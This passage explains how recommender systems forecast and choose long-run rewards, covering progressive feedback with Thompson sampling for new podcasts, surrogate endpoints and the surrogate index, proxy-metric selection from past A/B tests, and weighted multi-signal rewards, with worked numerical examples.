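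On the first day, 42 of the 84 listeners come back, or 50%, which is 20 points more than expected. The estimate for that day moves by a fraction of the surprise:

$$\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2+0.05^2}=0.8$$

The estimate for the first day rises by 16 points, to 46%. The estimate for the second day rises by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the surprise, or about 13 points, to 33%, although the second day hasn't happened yet. Then 21 of the 84 listeners (25%) come back on the second day, and the system lowers both estimates.

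| | First-day return | Second-day return | Average return days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 30% ± 10 | 20% ± 10 | 0.50 ± 0.19 |
| After the first day | 46% ± 4.5 | 33% ± 7.0 | 0.79 ± 0.10 |
| After the second day | 44% ± 4.1 | 28% ± 4.1 | 0.72 ± 0.07 |

Nearly half of the uncertainty about the reward disappears before any listener's outcome is complete. The real version works the same way over 60 days. Averages over many listeners are nearly Gaussian, so it hardly matters that the underlying yes-or-no data are not.

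### Choosing while still unsure

Besides forecasting the reward, the system needs a rule for choosing what to recommend. Suppose an established show brings listeners back on 0.85 days, give or take 0.02. The new show's estimate is lower at every stage in the table, so a system that always picks the highest estimate would never recommend it, even if its true value is 0.95.

Zhang and colleagues use Thompson sampling to deal with this. For each recommendation, the system draws one plausible value for every show from its current probability distribution for that show's value, then picks the show with the highest draw. Each show's chance of selection therefore equals the probability, under the current distributions, that it is the best. In the example, the new show would get about 3% of recommendations at release, 27% after its strong first day and 3% again after the second. The first 3% reflects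 a starting estimate that the show is ordinary, based on little information about it, while the second reflects good evidence that it is somewhat worse than the established show.

*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) traces the method to a 1933 paper by Thompson on medical trials, where doctors want to learn which treatment works best while treating the patients in the trial as well as possible. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes the same balance between doing well now and gathering information that improves later choices.

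Thompson sampling's random draws are especially useful when feedback is slow. Many bandit methods pick the show with the highest optimistic estimate and change their choice only when new results arrive. Between updates, such a method could recommend the same uncertain show to every user. Thompson sampling instead spreads the day's recommendations over the plausible candidates.

### Regret and the value of early evidence

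Researchers judge bandit methods by regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option. If the best new show would bring a listener back on 8 days on average and the system recommends one that would bring her back on 3, the regret is 5 days. Cumulative regret is the total over all recommendations. It levels off if the method learns the best option and keeps growing at a steady rate if the method settles on a worse one.

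Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the expected regret per recommendation on day t:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}_t]\;\le\; e^{-\text{VoPF}(t)}\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2A\ln A}{\sigma^2/\tau^2+n_t}}\;+\;\text{a small rounding error}$$

A is the number of shows, σ is the standard deviation of the reward among listeners to the same show, τ is the standard deviation of the shows' average rewards, and n_t is the number of recommendations old enough to have complete outcomes. The limit for a system that waits for complete outcomes is σ times the square root. Progressive feedback multiplies that limit by the factor at the front.

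VoPF, the value of progressive feedback, measures how much the incomplete traces reduce uncertainty about a show's average reward beyond what complete traces already reveal, assuming every earlier user had received that show. For Gaussian beliefs, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the uncertainty without the incomplete traces to the uncertainty with them. In the two-day example, VoPF after the first day is ln(0.19/0.10), or about 0.64, so the factor is about 0.53 and the limit falls by almost half. If early listening doesn't help predict the reward, VoPF is 0 and the factor is 1.

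A related result bounds average regret over T days. When early feedback is uninformative, the 60-day delay adds a term proportional to 60/T to the bound, and recommending the shows to more people each day doesn't reduce that term. A perfect early signal removes it.

But the limit is far too high to serve as a forecast. The quartiles in Spotify's data suggest that τ is about 1.5 days. With 200 shows, no complete outcomes and worthless early feedback, the formula then allows a regret of about 69 days per recommendation, more than the maximum reward of 60. The limit is more useful for comparing kinds of feedback. In artificial problems with 20 options, Zhang and colleagues found that the measured advantage of progressive feedback over waiting closely followed the value they had calculated. The proof assumes that the prior (the belief at release) is correct.

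### Six months of simulated recommendations

To test the method on real listening data, the researchers fitted the prior to the 200 shows from late 2021 and then simulated recommendations of the 200 shows from early 2022. Each time the simulated system recommended a show, it received the trace of a randomly chosen listener to that show. Everyone in the data had already discovered the show, so the simulation tests stickiness but not whether people would accept the recommendation.

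The comparison covered four systems over 180 days. All used Thompson sampling and the fitted prior, and differed only in the feedback they used.

| Feedback | Result |
|---|---|
| Next-day return only | Regret kept growing at a steady rate |
| Complete 60-day outcomes only | No better than next-day return until day 60, then improved |
| Progressive feedback | Much less regret in the first 60 days, and close to the oracle throughout |
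| Oracle, which sees all 60 days at once | Least regret, but impossible in practice |

The system that learned from next-day returns quickly settled on a small set of mediocre shows. More data could not correct this, because the target was wrong. The system may have done reasonably well at first. The 2023 version of the paper describes it as keeping up with progressive feedback for about a month, while the 2026 version describes it as comparable to waiting until day 60. In both versions, it stopped improving.

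In another simulation, the catalogue held 60 shows, and each day a new show replaced the oldest. This time, waiting for the full 60-day reward did no better than using next-day returns, and possibly slightly worse, even after 340 days. This makes sense because a show left the catalogue just as its first complete outcomes came in. Progressive feedback had less than half the cumulative regret of either alternative.

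Progressive feedback did about as badly as waiting when it used an uninformative prior instead of the fitted one. The uninformative prior treated the days as unrelated, so a strong first week no longer raised the forecast for later weeks. It was also too wide, giving each day's return rate a standard deviation of 10 even though a rate has to lie between 0 and 1. Over 60 days, that implies a standard deviation of about 77 days for the total. The result shows that the method depends on past data, but not how accurate the prior has to be.

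### The A/B test

Spotify then tested progressive feedback for two months on the "Shows you might like" shelf. Both groups saw shows ranked by clickiness multiplied by stickiness, with the same clickiness model. The control group's stickiness estimates came from complete 60-day outcomes, with the fixed default for new shows. The treatment group's estimates also used incomplete traces, through a personalised version of the daily update. Both rankings therefore took long-term listening into account, and the test measured the benefit of learning about it before the 60 days were over.

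| Change from control | Recent releases | All shows on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| Discoveries per impression | Nearly +30% | Slightly down |
| 60-day active days per impression | Over +50% | +7% |
| 60-day minutes per impression | Over +50% | Over +10% |

The treatment showed recent releases about as often as the control did, but it chose different ones and showed them to different people. Six months later, the researchers had enough data to calculate how sticky each release was. The treatment had given more impressions to the stickiest shows, and fewer to the less sticky half, than the control had. This is good evidence that the gains came from identifying sticky shows early.

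The rise in discoveries is harder to explain, because the treatment changed only the stickiness estimates. Perhaps people who would stick with a new show are also more likely to try it, so that better stickiness estimates make up for poor clickiness predictions. Dividing 1.5 by 1.3 gives about 1.15, so each discovery of a recent release also led to at least 15% more active days.

Across the whole shelf, the new system produced slightly fewer first listens but more lasting ones, as in the earlier Spotify tests. But all these measures count only listening that follows directly from a tap on the shelf, so they cannot show whether it displaced other listening in the app. The earlier test on the same shelf is better evidence about displacement because it measured podcast minutes across the whole app.

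The test also left out Thompson sampling. The system ranked shows by its best estimates, without random draws, because deliberate exploration was not a priority for the teams that ran the test. The results therefore support the forecasting method, but the evidence for the complete algorithm comes from simulations. The system could still learn about new shows because people also find them through search and other parts of the app. If few people find a show that way, or its first listeners happen to dislike it, the system might never recommend it enough to estimate its value accurately.

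Spotify then tested the forecasting method on more shelves and on the podcast feed before rolling it out to all users. The rollout was gradual, so it served as another experiment.

### When new shows behave unlike old ones

The forecasts assume that early listening relates to later listening in new shows as it did in past ones. Suppose a publisher releases a short series all at once, and most listeners finish it in a day or two. In the two-day example, 42 of the 84 listeners come back on the first day as before, but only 4 come back on the second. The forecast for the second day was 33% with a standard deviation of 7 points, so the actual rate of about 5% is four standard deviations below it. Even after the system updates on that rate, its estimate drops only to 14%.

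The mistake came from the assumed link between the two days, so a larger audience on the first day would not have prevented it. With unlimited first-day listeners, the forecast for the second day would have been even higher, at 36%, with slightly less uncertainty. Only data on the second day's listening can correct the assumption. With a 60-day reward, a system could promote such a series for weeks before the evidence that listeners weren't returning outweighed their early enthusiasm.

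Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a limit on what a wrong prior can cost. Over H decisions, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior loses at most

$$2H^{2}\,\varepsilon\,B$$

in total expected reward, compared with Thompson sampling with the right one. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two options, and ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. If ε is 0.01 and average rewards lie between 0 and 1, ten decisions lose at most 2 in total, out of a possible 10. For 100 decisions, the limit is 200, which is more than the system could possibly lose.

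So the theorem is reassuring only for short runs with small errors. In very long runs, the data outweigh a wrong prior, as long as the prior doesn't rule out the truth. New podcasts fall between these cases, because a platform makes a huge number of recommendations in the first 60 days but learns about later listening only as the days pass. The main theorem assumes that each reward arrives right after the choice, so it doesn't address that delay.

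Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that past data may not produce an accurate prior. Their simulation was a fairly easy test because the old and new shows came out only months apart and had similar categories and stickiness. The A/B test was harder because the system had to handle whatever publishers released. A platform can also fit separate priors for different kinds of show, which would help with short series if the platform has enough past examples of them and can recognise a new one at release.

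Lee and colleagues advise teams to check periodically whether the options that score best on a proxy still do best on the real goal. With a 60-day reward, that check lags by two months. If people who discover shows in March lose interest sooner than those who discovered shows in January, the team will not have the complete outcomes to confirm it until May.

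## How can a platform tell whether an early signal predicts the long-run goal?

A signal can accurately predict which users will stay and still be a poor indicator of what would make them stay. Thumbtack's simulated proxy failed in much the same way.

In an invented example, half of a music service's users have a long commute. They average 20 streams a week, and 90% of them still subscribe after six months. The other half average 5 streams, and 75% still subscribe. Each extra weekly stream is associated with one extra percentage point of retention, so a model that predicts retention from streams will do well. Suppose the service then changes its app and everyone streams three more songs a week. The model predicts a 3-point rise in retention. But if commuters stay because they have a daily use for the service, retention may not change at all, because the new app doesn't give anyone another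 daily use for it.

Platforms expect this kind of bias. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They broadly agreed that active users tend to stay partly because of traits such as having free time, which recommendations don't change.

### Prentice's condition

Medical researchers faced this problem first. A trial that counts deaths can take many years, so they would rather measure something earlier, such as tumour size or blood pressure. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, reserved the word "surrogate" for an early outcome that meets a strict condition. Testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome.

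For a recommender, let Z be the version of the system a user gets, S the early signal and Y the long-run outcome. The condition is

$$P(Y\mid S,Z)=P(Y\mid S)$$

An early signal can stand in for the long-run goal only if, once you know a user's signal, also knowing which version of the product she had doesn't improve your prediction of whether she will stay. The signal must also help predict whether she will stay, since otherwise a change in it would not be evidence of a change in retention.

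A surrogate that works for one treatment can fail for another. Prentice suggests that blood pressure may stand in for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, 30-second streams might be a fair way to compare two rankings of the same playlists but a poor way to compare an app that autoplays songs with one that doesn't.

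Prentice's main example is breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry very little risk of death, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they were screened.

A cut-off for streams has to meet the same two requirements. Among users who play at least 30 seconds, the chance of staying must be the same under the old and new recommenders, and the same must be true among users who play less. A recommender that gets people past 30 seconds with misleading covers fails the first requirement.

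### When the signal rises and the goal falls

Suppose a music service introduces autoplay, and 30-second streams rise from 10 to 12 per user per week. Past data link each extra stream to a 0.5-point increase in retention, so the team predicts a gain of 1 point. But autoplay also annoys people, which directly lowers retention by 2 points.

| | Without autoplay | Prediction with autoplay | Result with autoplay |
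|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second streams per week | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Retention | 80% | 81% | 79% |

The prediction fails because annoyance affects retention other than through the number of streams. It fails even if the 0.5-point figure is accurate and reflects a true effect of streaming rather than a by-product of commuting. Prentice's condition doesn't hold, because among users with the same number of streams, those with autoplay are less likely to stay.

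Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, used the name "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the true outcome, but the treatment makes the true outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets the formal criteria that statisticians had proposed.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac deaths. Later trials found that people who took it had a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

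VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging the danger in advance, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out:

- Could the treatment harm the outcome directly? Autoplay does.
- Could something else explain the link between the surrogate and the outcome? Commuting does in the first example.
- Could the treatment change the surrogate for one set of people while the surrogate matters for another?

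For the last of these, suppose an extra weekly stream adds 1 point of retention for new users and nothing for long-standing users, who would stay anyway. Half of all users are new. After a redesign, long-standing users play 4 more streams a week and new users play 1 fewer, so the average rises by 1.5. An extra stream adds 0.5 points on average, so the forecast is a gain of 0.75 points. But retention falls by 0.5 points, because only the new users' change affects it. Pinterest's first penalty for short views also looked good on average while less active users were drifting away.

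Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe did not think reversals were common. Microsoft's researchers, for instance, reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But most of this evidence compares early and late values of the same metric. A 30-second stream and a subscription are different outcomes, so metrics based on them can diverge more easily.

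Ranking changes that affect content quality have also had early effects that later reversed. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking, including a penalty for clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active.

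A recommender that learns from a short-term reward continually makes changes of this kind, so it is not very reassuring that reversals are rare among product tests in general.

### The surrogate index

If one early signal misses part of the effect, a platform can try using several. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed this idea into the surrogate index, a prediction of each user's long-run outcome based on her early signals and background.

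The platform first fits a model to older data in which the long-run outcomes are complete:

$$h(s,x)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x\big]$$

Here s is the set of early signals and x is what the platform knew about the user beforehand. In a new A/B test, the platform calculates h for every user as soon as the early signals arrive. It then estimates the long-run effect as the average of h in the group with the new version minus the average in the control group.

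In the autoplay example, suppose people also close the app in the middle of a song five more times a week. If past data link each of these exits to a loss of 0.4 points, the index predicts

$$2\times 0.5-5\times 0.4=-1$$

which is the right answer. This works because the annoyance shows up in the early data. If annoyed users simply let their subscriptions lapse at the end of the month, the index would still predict a gain.

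For the method to work, the early signals must predict the outcome well, carry the whole effect of the change, and share no unmeasured causes with the outcome. The relationship in the older data must also hold in the new test. Spotify's calibration check on its podcast banner partly tested this last assumption. According to Sigerson and colleagues, many participants found the assumptions dubious, and those from media companies questioned whether anyone could ever remove the confounding between short-term and long-term engagement.

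A permanent change to a recommender breaks the first assumption almost by definition, because it keeps affecting users after the early signals are measured. For example, two weeks of data on autoplay cannot capture annoyance that users feel in the third week. The assumption is easier to defend for a reward given to a single recommendation, which is over quickly, than for a metric used to evaluate a new version of the whole system.

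The index can also make results look more certain than they are. Predicted outcomes vary less between users than real ones do, so the index's confidence intervals are often much narrower than those based on real outcomes. These intervals account for chance but not for the possibility that the index's assumptions are wrong. A large enough autoplay test that used only streams could show a predicted gain of 0.9 to 1.1 points even if retention fell.

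### How well does the index work?

The largest published check comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared decisions made after 14 days with decisions made after 63 days. The 200 tests of personalisation algorithms had 1,098 test arms, each a version that Netflix compared with a control.

The team used a simple form of the index, a linear regression that predicted each member's daily average of a metric over 63 days from its values on each of the first 14 days. They trained it either on the same members' behaviour before the test or on data from a similar test, and the two versions produced very similar results.

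| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same launch decision from 14 days as from 63 | About 95% |
| Precision: launches by the index that the 63-day result supported | 79% |
| Recall: launches supported by the 63-day result that the index found | 65% |
| Launches by the index that were significantly harmful at 63 days | None |

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. Together with the precision and recall, it implies that only about 96 arms in 1,000 deserved a launch on the 63-day data. The index would find 62 of them, miss 34 and add about 17 others. A company that never launched anything would have agreed with the 63-day decision about 90% of the time. (The paper also gives 95% as the agreement between statistical conclusions. But the index left about 86.5% of results inconclusive, against 79% for the direct measurement, so those conclusions can have matched at most 92.5% of the time.)

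The absence of harmful launches is more reassuring. Zhang and colleagues at Netflix also argue that the company can accept missing a third of the good versions, because shorter tests could let it run up to four times as many tests, and it would need only about 53% more to find the same number of improvements. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the current ones and cost little to test.

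Some of the agreement is automatic, though, because the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average. A chance rise in those days raises both numbers. The study also covers only "auto-surrogates", which predict a metric from its own earlier values, so it doesn't test whether clicks or plays can stand in for retention.

Participants in the 2026 workshop said that auto-surrogates are hard to beat. But auto-surrogates don't suit every goal. A one-week test contains no early version of the goal "active at least once this month", and on a travel site most users won't book anything during the test.

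Newer evidence on predictions from ordinary user data is mixed. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goli and colleagues of a 21-month experiment at the internet radio service Pandora. Pandora varied how many advertisements people heard, so the researchers could compare the true long-run effects with estimates from various observational methods. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Waiting a little longer would not have solved the problem, since effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

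Participants from two organisations reported that their observational indexes usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-run outcomes. But those organisations may have too few long tests to notice when an index fails, as participants acknowledged.

### Learning from past tests instead of past users

A platform with an archive of A/B tests can compare tests rather than people. For each test, it records how much the new version changed the early signal and how much it changed the long-run goal. If the versions that raised the signal usually raised the goal too, the signal is promising. Random assignment puts about the same share of commuters in each group, so they no longer distort the comparison.

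The two groups never contain quite the same share of commuters. If a new version has no effect but its group happens to contain slightly more commuters, streams and retention will both look a little better. Across hundreds of such tests, the two measures will seem to rise and fall together even though none of the versions affected either one.

Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google illustrate the size of this problem with simulated data in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*. The true effects on the proxy and the goal have a correlation of only 0.2. The noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance, so the measured effects have a correlation of

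$$\frac{0.2+2\times0.7}{1+2}\approx 0.53$$

In Google's real tests, the noise in many proxies correlated at about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term metric. The paper's method estimates this noise within each test and separates it from the true effects. A simpler remedy is to randomly split each test's users in half and measure the signal in one half and the goal in the other, so that a surplus of commuters in the first half doesn't affect the goal measured in the second.

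Once the noise is out of the way, the team has to decide which proxy is best. Tripuraneni and colleagues define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the goal:

$$\text{quality}=\frac{\text{correlation of the true effects}}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\text{noise variance of the proxy}}{\text{variance of its true effects}}}}$$

The best proxy can depend on the number of users in a test, because larger tests have less noise. In an invented example, return visits correlate closely with the long-run goal (0.9) but are noisy, while streams correlate with it less (0.5) but are less noisy. Streams may then be the better proxy in a small test, and return visits in a large one.

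| Proxy | Noise ratio in a small test | Quality in a small test | Quality with eight times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 8 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Streams | 1 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The small test should measure streams, and the large one should measure return visits. A weighted mix of the two may do better than either alone, and the method calculates the weights for a test of any size.

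On 307 past tests from a large recommender, the mix of metrics had a quality of 0.302 on tests that the team held back from the fitting. The best single metric reached 0.258. By the paper's formula for sign errors, a quality of 0.302 means that the proxy moves in the same direction as the true long-run effect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many of those tests presumably had tiny effects, for which the wrong sign matters little, but the result is still modest for a method that makes good use of a very large archive.

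*Pareto optimal proxy metrics*, by Zito, Richardson and colleagues, treats sensitivity and agreement with the long-run goal as separate aims. Across more than 300 tests and 70 metrics, the metrics that detected effects most often tended to agree least with the goal. The early value of the goal metric agreed best but was the least sensitive. The method looks for mixes of metrics that can't improve on one property without getting worse on the other, and the team then picks one. It found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the goal metric and consistently moved in the same direction. But this agreement was calculated from noisy measured effects, so shared noise may have inflated it.

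Teams usually stop a test early if the new version is clearly bad, so an archive of long tests includes few of the harmful changes that are most important for a proxy to detect. A platform that relies on tests alone also needs at least as many long tests as there are signals in the proxy.

A relationship found in past tests can also disappear once people start to exploit it. A participant in the workshop gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 rises because of the notification, and the old relationship no longer applies. The danger is greater for a reward than for a test metric, because a team tests only a handful of new versions while a recommender searches its whole catalogue.

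### Searching the logs for a reward

Past tests are little help with a kind of reward that nobody has tried, so researchers at Google and Pinterest began with users' logs. They looked for behaviour that predicts when an occasional user will become a regular one, turned the best candidates into rewards, and ran live tests.

The Google study is *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). Both studies compared people who started with similarly low activity, so that the results would not merely reflect the fact that heavy users stay.

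| | Wang and colleagues, Google | Wang and colleagues, Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | 2 million users who visited rarely | Users active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks |
| What counts as a rise | Visiting often at the end of five months | At least three active days in each of the next two weeks |
| Share who rose | 2.3% | About 4% |
| Candidate signals | Variety, repetition, completion, lasting interests, time between visits to a page | About 1,000 features, built from 174 basic ones |
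| AUC | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.70 |

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks users. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen user who became active a higher score than a randomly chosen user who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A model that scores 0.70 ranks three in ten of these pairs in the wrong order.

The Google team followed users for 20 weeks. People who became frequent visitors explored more topics but also concentrated more on a few favourites. The share of items they finished or watched for a long time rose from below 20% to 46%. These changes happened as visits increased, so they could easily be a result of visiting more often. The predictive model avoided this problem by using only behaviour from the first four weeks.

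Its AUC of 0.69 is good for a forecast five months ahead among people with the same visiting frequency. But when the team also limited the comparison to users who had consumed a similar number of items at the start, the AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.63. Much of the original score had therefore come from how much people consumed. Two signals, the variety of topics and the time between visits to the home page, were consistently useful in these narrower groups.

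Wang and colleagues at Google argue that a signal is more likely to be a cause if it stays important when they resample the users. This is weak evidence, because resampling the same people reproduces the same confounding. If an extra hour of free time each evening leads some users both to explore more topics and to return more often, those two behaviors will still be correlated after resampling.

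At Pinterest, how the team measured a behaviour could reverse its apparent effect. A user who normally clicks on 5 of every 100 Pins she sees might one day see 400 and click on 12. That is a lot of clicks for her, but her click rate has fallen to 3%. When the team compared each behaviour with the user's own history without correcting for the number of Pins she saw, clicks were associated with a lasting rise in activity. After the correction, the association reversed. Shallow browsing across many kinds of content showed the same reversal.

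Saves, exploring from one Pin to the next through related recommendations, and engaging deeply with varied content all stayed positive under both measures. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest conclude that how people engage is a better predictor than how much they see.

The sign change is a good reason to distrust clicks, but the corrected figures aren't causal effects either. If a click leads someone to look at more Pins, correcting for the number of Pins removes part of the click's effect.

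The team then connected the behaviours in a chain, from deeper actions to longer sessions, faster return and better retention. After opening and saving a Pin on the home feed, users went on to an average of 7.8 further feed views, compared with 4.45 from the home feed alone. The median time before returning was 2.2 hours shorter after sessions above five minutes than after those below. The paper acknowledges that all of this evidence is observational. Someone planning a new kitchen, for example, might save Pins, browse for an hour and return the next morning because of the project, without any of these behaviours causing the next.

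### Did rewarding these behaviours bring people back?

Google's first new reward was for variety. It multiplied the ordinary reward for an item that the user consumed by

$$\exp\big[5\,(D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}})\big]$$

where D is the entropy of her topics over two weeks, with and without that item. An item that raises entropy by 0.1 earns about 1.65 times its usual reward, and one that lowers it by 0.1 earns about 0.61 times. An item that she ignores still earns nothing, so the recommender gains little by showing obscure topics at random.

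In a live test, measures of overall enjoyment and long-term visiting frequency both rose, and the gains grew as the test went on. This is better evidence that encouraging variety can help than the observational research on Spotify's listeners, although the measure of long-term visiting was a proxy.

The second reward multiplied an item's usual reward by 11 if the user returned to the home page within a set time and properly consumed something there. Home-page visits increased, as expected, since the system rewarded them. The more telling results are that visiting frequency rose overall, mainly among people who had visited rarely, and that they consumed more satisfying items.

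Pinterest's deeper-session reward gives a recommended Pin credit for what the user does later in the session:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-1}r_i$$

Here r_i is the value of the action at step i, and γ is again a discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a save at the second step and a download at the fourth, each worth 1, give the original Pin a reward of 0.9 + 0.73 = 1.63.

The new-interest reward favours Pins unlike anything in the user's history. The system represents Pins and past interests as lists of numbers and measures their similarity on a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. If the user engages with a Pin that scores below 0.6 against every past interest, that example counts twice in training.

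| Reward and place | Successful sessions | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions, home feed | +0.36% | Time in the app +0.10%, downloads and screenshots +0.7% each, weekly active users +0.1% |
| Deeper sessions, Related Pins | +0.15% | Weekly active users also rose |
| Deeper sessions, notifications | +0.14% | Weekly active users about +0.11% |
| Deeper sessions, search | Not given | Searches that led to an action such as a click or save +0.25% |
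| New interests, home feed | +0.1% | Saves +0.42%, Pin clicks +0.32%, time in the app +0.15% |

The home-feed figures for deeper sessions come from a version that rewarded downloads and screenshots. In that version, less active users gained twice as much as core users (0.48% against 0.24%), which is encouraging because the screening had focused on people with low activity. Another version, which rewarded saves, raised successful sessions by 0.16%.

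Of these measures, weekly active users is the closest to retention, and a rise of 0.1% means one more active user for every thousand. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest report no gain in weekly active users from the new-interest reward. The share of weekly users who engaged with at least two interests rose by 0.18%, but that measure is close to what the system was rewarding.

These experiments are much better evidence for the rewards than the chain of correlations was. They don't confirm the chain, because the deeper-session reward could bring people back for some reason other than longer sessions. The home-feed tests lasted only three to four weeks, but that was long enough to count how many low-activity users went on to two weeks of at least three active days. The screening model had predicted this rise, but the paper doesn't report the count.

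Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that even a few long experiments are worth running, because a platform cannot validate a surrogate without them. But a contextual bandit keeps learning from new data, so by the end of a year-long test its policy may differ a good deal from the one the platform set out to judge.

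## How are several signals combined into one reward?

A song in a music app can lead to a stream, a save, a skip or a hide, and a recommender that learns from all of them still needs one number to rank by. The usual solution is a weighted sum. A model predicts the chance p of each response k from user u to item i, and the system multiplies each prediction by a weight w and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{k} w_k\,p_k(u,i)$$

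In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), who work at the social media company ShareChat, describe this as by far the most common approach in practice. They cite public descriptions of Facebook and TikTok, as well as Twitter, which published its exact weights.

Here are two songs with invented predictions:

| | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|
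| Chance of a 30-second stream | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Chance of a save | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Score if a save is worth 2 streams | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Score if a save is worth 5 streams | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The last two rows have different winners even though the predictions are the same. Over 1,000 impressions, song A brings 150 more streams and song B brings 60 more saves, so song B wins only if a save is worth more than 150/60 = 2.5 streams. Better predictions of streams and saves wouldn't help the team decide whether to value a save above or below 2.5 streams, because that depends on how a save affects the long-run goal.

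A team can put the weights into the reward before training, or it can predict each response separately and apply the weights when ranking. With accurate predictions, both methods give the same expected score. Separate predictions are more convenient because the team can change a weight without retraining the model.

A weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose song C has a 0.62 chance of a stream and a 0.045 chance of a save. Neither A nor B beats it on both, but C never ranks first whatever the weights, because A scores higher whenever a save is worth less than 3.2 streams and B scores higher whenever a save is worth more than 2. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) suggests learning a varied set of policies and letting a person choose between them, which at least lets that person see the trade-off.

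### Rare signals and penalties

The rate of a rare response is hard to estimate, and a large weight magnifies the error. Suppose the system has shown songs A and B 100 times each, and a save is worth 5 streams. We would expect only 2 saves for song A and 8 for song B, so a few people's saves can change the scores a lot. Song B's true score is 0.15 higher, but the standard error of the measured gap is between 0.16 and 0.18, mostly because of the saves. The system would wrongly rank song A first about one time in five.

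Dividing each signal by its average frequency puts all signals on the same scale, but it bases their weights only on rarity. If 60% of impressions lead to a stream and 4% to a save, a save is worth 15 streams only because saves are rarer. A large weight on a rare action also gives a lot of influence to the few users who take it. Jeunen and colleagues cite a 2021 *Washington Post* report on Facebook's formula, whose headline gives the weights as five points for anger and one for a "like".

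Skips and hides enter the sum with negative weights. If 3% of users hide song A, 1% hide song B and each hide subtracts 10 points, song A's score falls by 0.30 and song B's by 0.10. Song B then scores higher even when a save is worth only 2 streams. But people may skip a favourite song because they heard it an hour ago, and most people who dislike a song never hide it. A penalty can also easily be wrong for one group of users, as Pinterest's first penalty for short views was.

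When an RL system adds up rewards over a session, penalties can also lead it to drive listeners away. If the average song scores −0.1, a session of 20 songs totals −2, while a session that ends after one song totals −0.1. A bandit doesn't have this problem, because lowering every song's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking.

### Reward engineering at Netflix

*Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company revises its reward, a process the paper calls reward engineering. The team forms a hypothesis about which behaviour reflects lasting satisfaction, writes a new reward to match, trains a new bandit policy on it, and runs an A/B test.

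The simplest reward is 1 if the member plays a recommended title and 0 otherwise. Pan and colleagues at Netflix consider this a strong baseline, but warn that optimizing for it too heavily promotes clickbait. A richer reward also depends on whether the member finishes the title and gives it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Pan and colleagues don't publish their formula, but an invented one might give 1 point for a play, 3 for finishing, 2 for a thumbs-up and −5 for a thumbs-down. If a member finishes a series and gives it a thumbs-up, the recommendation scores 6. If they finish it and give it a thumbs-down, it scores −1, which is less than the 1 point it would get if they gave up after the first episode. A reward based on hours watched would instead score the finished but disliked series above the abandoned one.

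Much of this feedback arrives late or never. A member may watch a few minutes on the first day and take weeks to finish, and many members never touch the thumbs. Instead of waiting, Netflix predicts the missing feedback for each training example from the feedback it already has. Suppose that after the first evening a model gives a member a 40% chance of finishing a series, a 10% chance of giving it a thumbs-up and a 2% chance of giving it a thumbs-down. With the invented weights, the reward is

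$$1+0.40\times3+0.10\times2-0.02\times5=2.3$$

A week later she has watched five of the eight episodes. The chance of finishing is now 90% and the chance of a thumbs-up is 25%, so the reward rises to 4.1. Spotify applies the same principle to forecast 60-day listening, but it predicts only that one quantity, whereas Netflix predicts several and combines them.

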